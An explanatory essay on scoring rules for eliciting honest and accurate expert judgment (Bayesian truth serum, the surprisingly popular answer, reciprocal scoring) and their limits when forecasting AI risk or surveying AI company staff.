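Researchers have compared the index with accuracy on tasks with known answers. The rank correlation between the two was 0.68 for 12 experienced golfers putting from different distances and about 0.46 for 20 students doing sums in their heads. The golf result is impressive because the researchers calculated the index from how far each ball travelled, without using the target's position.

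In the golf test, how close a golfer came to the group's average shot was an even better guide, with a correlation of 0.89. But the golfers were experienced and could see the target, while AI researchers may share a mistaken idea of which methods will work.

*Performance-based assessment of expertise* observes that people need experts mainly where there are no correct answers to check the experts against, and applies the index to data from earlier studies, including one on auditors. An organiser could collect dozens of research proposals or test transcripts and use the index on them in a similar way, but couldn't use it for a single question such as whether people will lose control of AI this century, because the researcher would have no different cases to tell apart.

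### Paying for honest answers

Experts may also hide what they think. Suppose an organiser asks an AI company's staff whether they have ever kept quiet about a safety concern. Someone who has may say no because admitting it is embarrassing, and nobody else can check her answer.

In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a method called Bayesian truth serum for such questions. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores:

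ln(share who gave it / share people predicted)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40% of the staff say yes, but everyone predicted 25%. A yes answer then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and a no answer scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. The staff who said yes score higher, even though they are in the minority, because their answer was more common than predicted.

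A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of how the group will answer. For each answer, the analyst multiplies its actual share by ln(the person's predicted share / the actual share), then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores 0. Predicting 25% yes and 75% no scores 0.40 × ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.60 × ln(0.75/0.60) = −0.05. If both parts count equally, people who made that prediction get a total of 0.42 if they said yes and −0.28 if they said no.

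Honesty can pay because people reasonably treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that the share of staff who have kept quiet is either 20% or 50%, with equal odds. Someone who has kept quiet herself will then think 50% more likely, and expect a share of about 41%. Someone who hasn't will expect about 32%. Each therefore expects their own answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. If everyone else answers honestly, these are their expected scores from the first part:

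| | Answering yes | Answering no |
|---|---|---|
| Has kept quiet | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Has not kept quiet | −0.19 | 0.02 |

The mathematics requires a group large enough that no single answer changes the totals, and a panel of 12 would be far too small. It also requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how common each answer might be, and to update them in the same way if they have the same experience. AI safety researchers are doubtful candidates for shared starting beliefs, because they often disagree about how common their views are. Finally, answering honestly is the best strategy only for people who expect the others to be honest.

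The experimental results are encouraging. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study which found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, Prelec and two colleagues offered some of them a charity donation that depended on their score. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Nobody knows the true figure, but the higher one is probably closer to it, because few people have a reason to confess falsely to fraud.

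A later method, choice-matching, is easier to explain. As Karger and colleagues describe it, a person's score depends partly on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted everyone's answers. If she lies about her own answer, her score will depend partly on people whose experience differs from hers and who, she thinks, will probably predict less well.

These methods could help an organiser find out what AI company staff have seen or privately believe, but they can't show whether those beliefs are true. If everyone wrongly believes that a model is safe, they can all answer truthfully and the organiser will still get the wrong answer.

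### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy adapted the same idea to choose between answers to factual questions. Their 2017 rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people gave a different one.

The best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say "yes" because it is a large, famous city, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say "no", but they also know that the mistake is common. In an invented case, 65% of people might say "yes" after predicting, on average, that 77% would. "No" would then get 35%, more than the predicted 23%, so the rule would choose "no".

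Across 490 questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. It works when the people who know the answer also know that many others will get it wrong.

Suppose 40% of a group of researchers say that a safety method will fail on more capable models, and everyone had predicted that only 25% would say so. The rule would select failure, although most of the group expect the method to work. That would be sensible if some of the 40% had seen the method fail in unpublished tests and knew that most of their colleagues hadn't. But the figures could be the same if a famous researcher's enthusiasm had led everyone to underestimate how many of their colleagues had doubts. The result would then reflect a mistake about people's opinions and give the organiser no evidence about the method.

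The rule also picks an answer but gives no probability. If an organiser asks whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 40% will both say no. The organiser could instead ask whether the probability is above 10%, but then there would be no true answers to test the rule against, and possibly no group that knows more than the rest.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

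Reciprocal scoring can be used for probabilities and other numbers. An organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The organiser can pay them on the day the forecasts come in, even if the question is about 2100.

When forecasters are scored on how well they agree, each should aim for the truth if they expect the others to do the same. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning an answer that people can settle on without talking to each other. But other answers may be easier to settle on. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They can all say zero without doing any work,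 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer.

Karger and colleagues solve this by assuming that at least one person always does the careful work and that the others know it. They also assume that everyone who does the work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. This second assumption is plausible for next month's oil price but not for AI risk. In the eight-week collaboration, the two sides worked hard and knew each other's arguments but still disagreed widely at the end. A forecaster in such a dispute has to judge what the evidence shows and also guess which side the other team will take.

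### An experiment with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested how reciprocal scoring affects accuracy, using ten questions whose answers would be known within a month, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes on 30 June 2021. They analysed forecasts from 1,284 people recruited online and randomly assigned to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes awarded for the best Brier scores. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third entered a $100 lottery regardless of what they forecast.

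Karger and colleagues measured each person's error on a scale where zero was the lottery group's mean error and one unit was its standard deviation. Lower scores are better. The main measure used only each person's middle estimate, while the secondary measure also used the lower and higher values in their range.

| Group | Median error, main measure | Median error, secondary measure |
|---|---|---|
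| Prizes for Brier scores | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the main measure, the two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. On the secondary measure, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). The two incentive groups also spent about the same time on the survey (41 and 44 minutes), compared with 37 minutes for the lottery group.

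The experiment shows that people will forecast seriously for a prize that doesn't depend on the outcome, but some of the difference between the reciprocal and lottery groups may come from their instructions rather than how they were paid. Karger and colleagues told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate, and that the best way to win was therefore to be as accurate as possible. They told the lottery group to answer naturally, as if talking to friends.

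The advice to the reciprocal group was also true. The 17 superforecasters in the experiment had a median error of −0.87, much better than anyone else's, so matching them meant getting closer to the right answer. But if superforecasters are wrong about the chance of human extinction, people who match them will win prizes for wrong forecasts.

### Ranking pandemic policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method to estimate how many lives various US policies would save from COVID-19, a question nobody could settle. Two teams of about a dozen people with strong forecasting records spent two weeks forecasting deaths, first with no sudden change of policy, then under each of 11 policies and two combinations, such as a mask mandate with a three-week stay-at-home order and free masks.

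Karger and colleagues told forecasters to suppose that each policy started immediately and nothing else changed. Without that instruction, forecasters asked how many people will die if the government requires masks may give a high number, because a government is more likely to require masks in a severe outbreak. It would then look as though masks cause deaths. This problem is common, and it also affects questions about AI, since governments are more likely to restrict AI after a frightening accident.

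The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected the combination with masks and the stay-at-home order to save the most lives that year (a median estimate of 48,000) and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save none. Some later research was consistent with their ranking, such as a European study which also found that banning only large gatherings was among the less effective measures. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, although the teams had ranked them as the best single policy. Governments defined their orders differently, so none of these comparisons is a clean test of the teams' ranking.

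The forecasts of total deaths were easier to check. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000 deaths, and the forecasters typically gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By 29 September 2021, the United States had reported almost 317,000 for the year. The forecasters could have been wrong about the total but right about which policies would help most. Still, the two teams' agreement shouldn't make anyone confident in the estimates of lives saved, especially because both had read the same epidemiological models and news.

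In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. All seven said one reason was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong.

### What only one person knows

Karger and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of why people should report what they believe. A forecaster cares to some extent about being right, which the model represents by α, and to some extent about the prize for agreeing with the others, represented by π. Her best forecast is:

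(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

The 2021 paper leaves out the division by α + π, which the 2022 report restores. Without that division, someone who cares equally about both (α = π = 1) and expects both figures to be 10 would forecast 20 instead of 10.

In the model, each person has only her own evidence. Everyone's evidence is unbiased, so her best guess about the others' average is also her best guess about the truth. She therefore reports what she believes, however large the prize is, and a larger prize only makes her work harder.

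Real forecasters also share public information, which changes this result. Suppose a published study suggests that a safety method fails in 10% of cases, and a researcher's own unpublished tests suggest 30%. If both are equally reliable, her honest estimate is 20%. But the other forecasters have read the study and haven't seen her tests, so she expects their average to be closer to 10%. To agree with them, she would have to give a forecast below 20%.

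The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed this kind of problem in 2002. Let r be the share of the reward that comes from agreement, or π/(α + π), and let w be the weight that everyone gives to their private evidence. When public and private evidence are equally reliable, an honest estimate gives half the weight to each. A forecaster's own tests then have a weight of ½ in her estimate of the truth, but only w/2 in her estimate of the others' average. Combining the two gives:

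w = (1 − r) × ½ + r × w/2

Solving this gives w = (1 − r)/(2 − r).

| Share of reward for agreement | Weight on private evidence | The researcher's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 20% |
| Half | 1/3 | 16.7% |
| Nine tenths | 0.09 | 11.8% |

If she cares only about the prize, she should ignore her own tests. An organiser who averages many such forecasts will mostly get the published figure back and lose much of the private knowledge he recruited experts for. A larger prize makes this worse because it increases r, although Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to get people to work harder.

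One proposed solution to the problem of private information is to use large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose someone has read an obscure article, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should take the article into account.

That works for an article anyone could find, but less well for confidential test results or a skill that someone can't put into words. If each of the 50 people on the other team has only a 1% chance of having the same information, there is a 61% chance that none of them has it. If the information is confidential, the chances aren't independent either, because people outside the company will probably all lack it. In AI safety, such private information may be the main reason to ask a company's own researchers.

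Karger and colleagues also reply to other objections. One is that a forecaster might expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias, so the researchers recruit people with good records, whom everyone can expect to be fair. To discourage laziness, they suggest that members contribute regularly to team discussions and compete to write the best explanations. To prevent friends on different teams from coordinating their answers in advance, they suggest keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

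In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. They propose asking people for their own forecasts as well as their predictions of the other team's forecasts. The researcher with the unpublished tests could then say that she believes 20% but expects others to say 12%. The organiser could look into the gap, though he would have tested only the second figure by the time he paid her.

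### Did better predictors of others worry less?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for some of its prizes. According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers also relied on people with good records to give honest impressions of extinction risk, though they had little direct incentive to do so.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave the lowest probabilities for AI risk. This would be a reason to trust the less worried participants if predicting others' forecasts were as good a test as predicting events. There is some evidence that people who predict others well also forecast short-range events well, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range events. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between accuracy on the tournament's early questions and how worried participants were.

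The result could also come from the scoring method. Suppose the typical forecast in a tournament is 1%, but people overestimate how much others agree with them, so each person guesses that the typical forecast is halfway between 1% and their own.

- Someone whose own forecast is 0.5% guesses 0.75%, which is only a quarter of a point out.
- Someone whose own forecast is 20% guesses 10.5%, which is 9.5 points out.

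If the other participants were mostly AI safety researchers whose typical forecast was 20%, the second person's guess would be exactly right and the first person's would be almost ten points off. Their ranking would reverse, though neither had learned anything about AI. The worried participants in the tournament overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, so this effect probably explains at least part of the result.

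Scoring people on how well they predict other people's forecasts would be very useful if it identified good forecasters, because an organiser could do it within days. *The forecasting proficiency test*, an essay by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, says that separating skill from lucky guesses takes about 100 questions, and that it took the project nine months. Before relying on the faster score, the organiser would have to check, on questions that have since resolved, that people who scored well were also more accurate forecasters.

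The test would be fairer if everyone had to predict the typical forecast of each camp separately. Sceptics and worried researchers would then each have to work out what the other camp believes, so neither would gain from belonging to the majority. Someone who predicted both forecasts well would probably understand the dispute, though they could still be wrong about which side is right. They might be a good person to write questions about the dispute or explain each side to the other.
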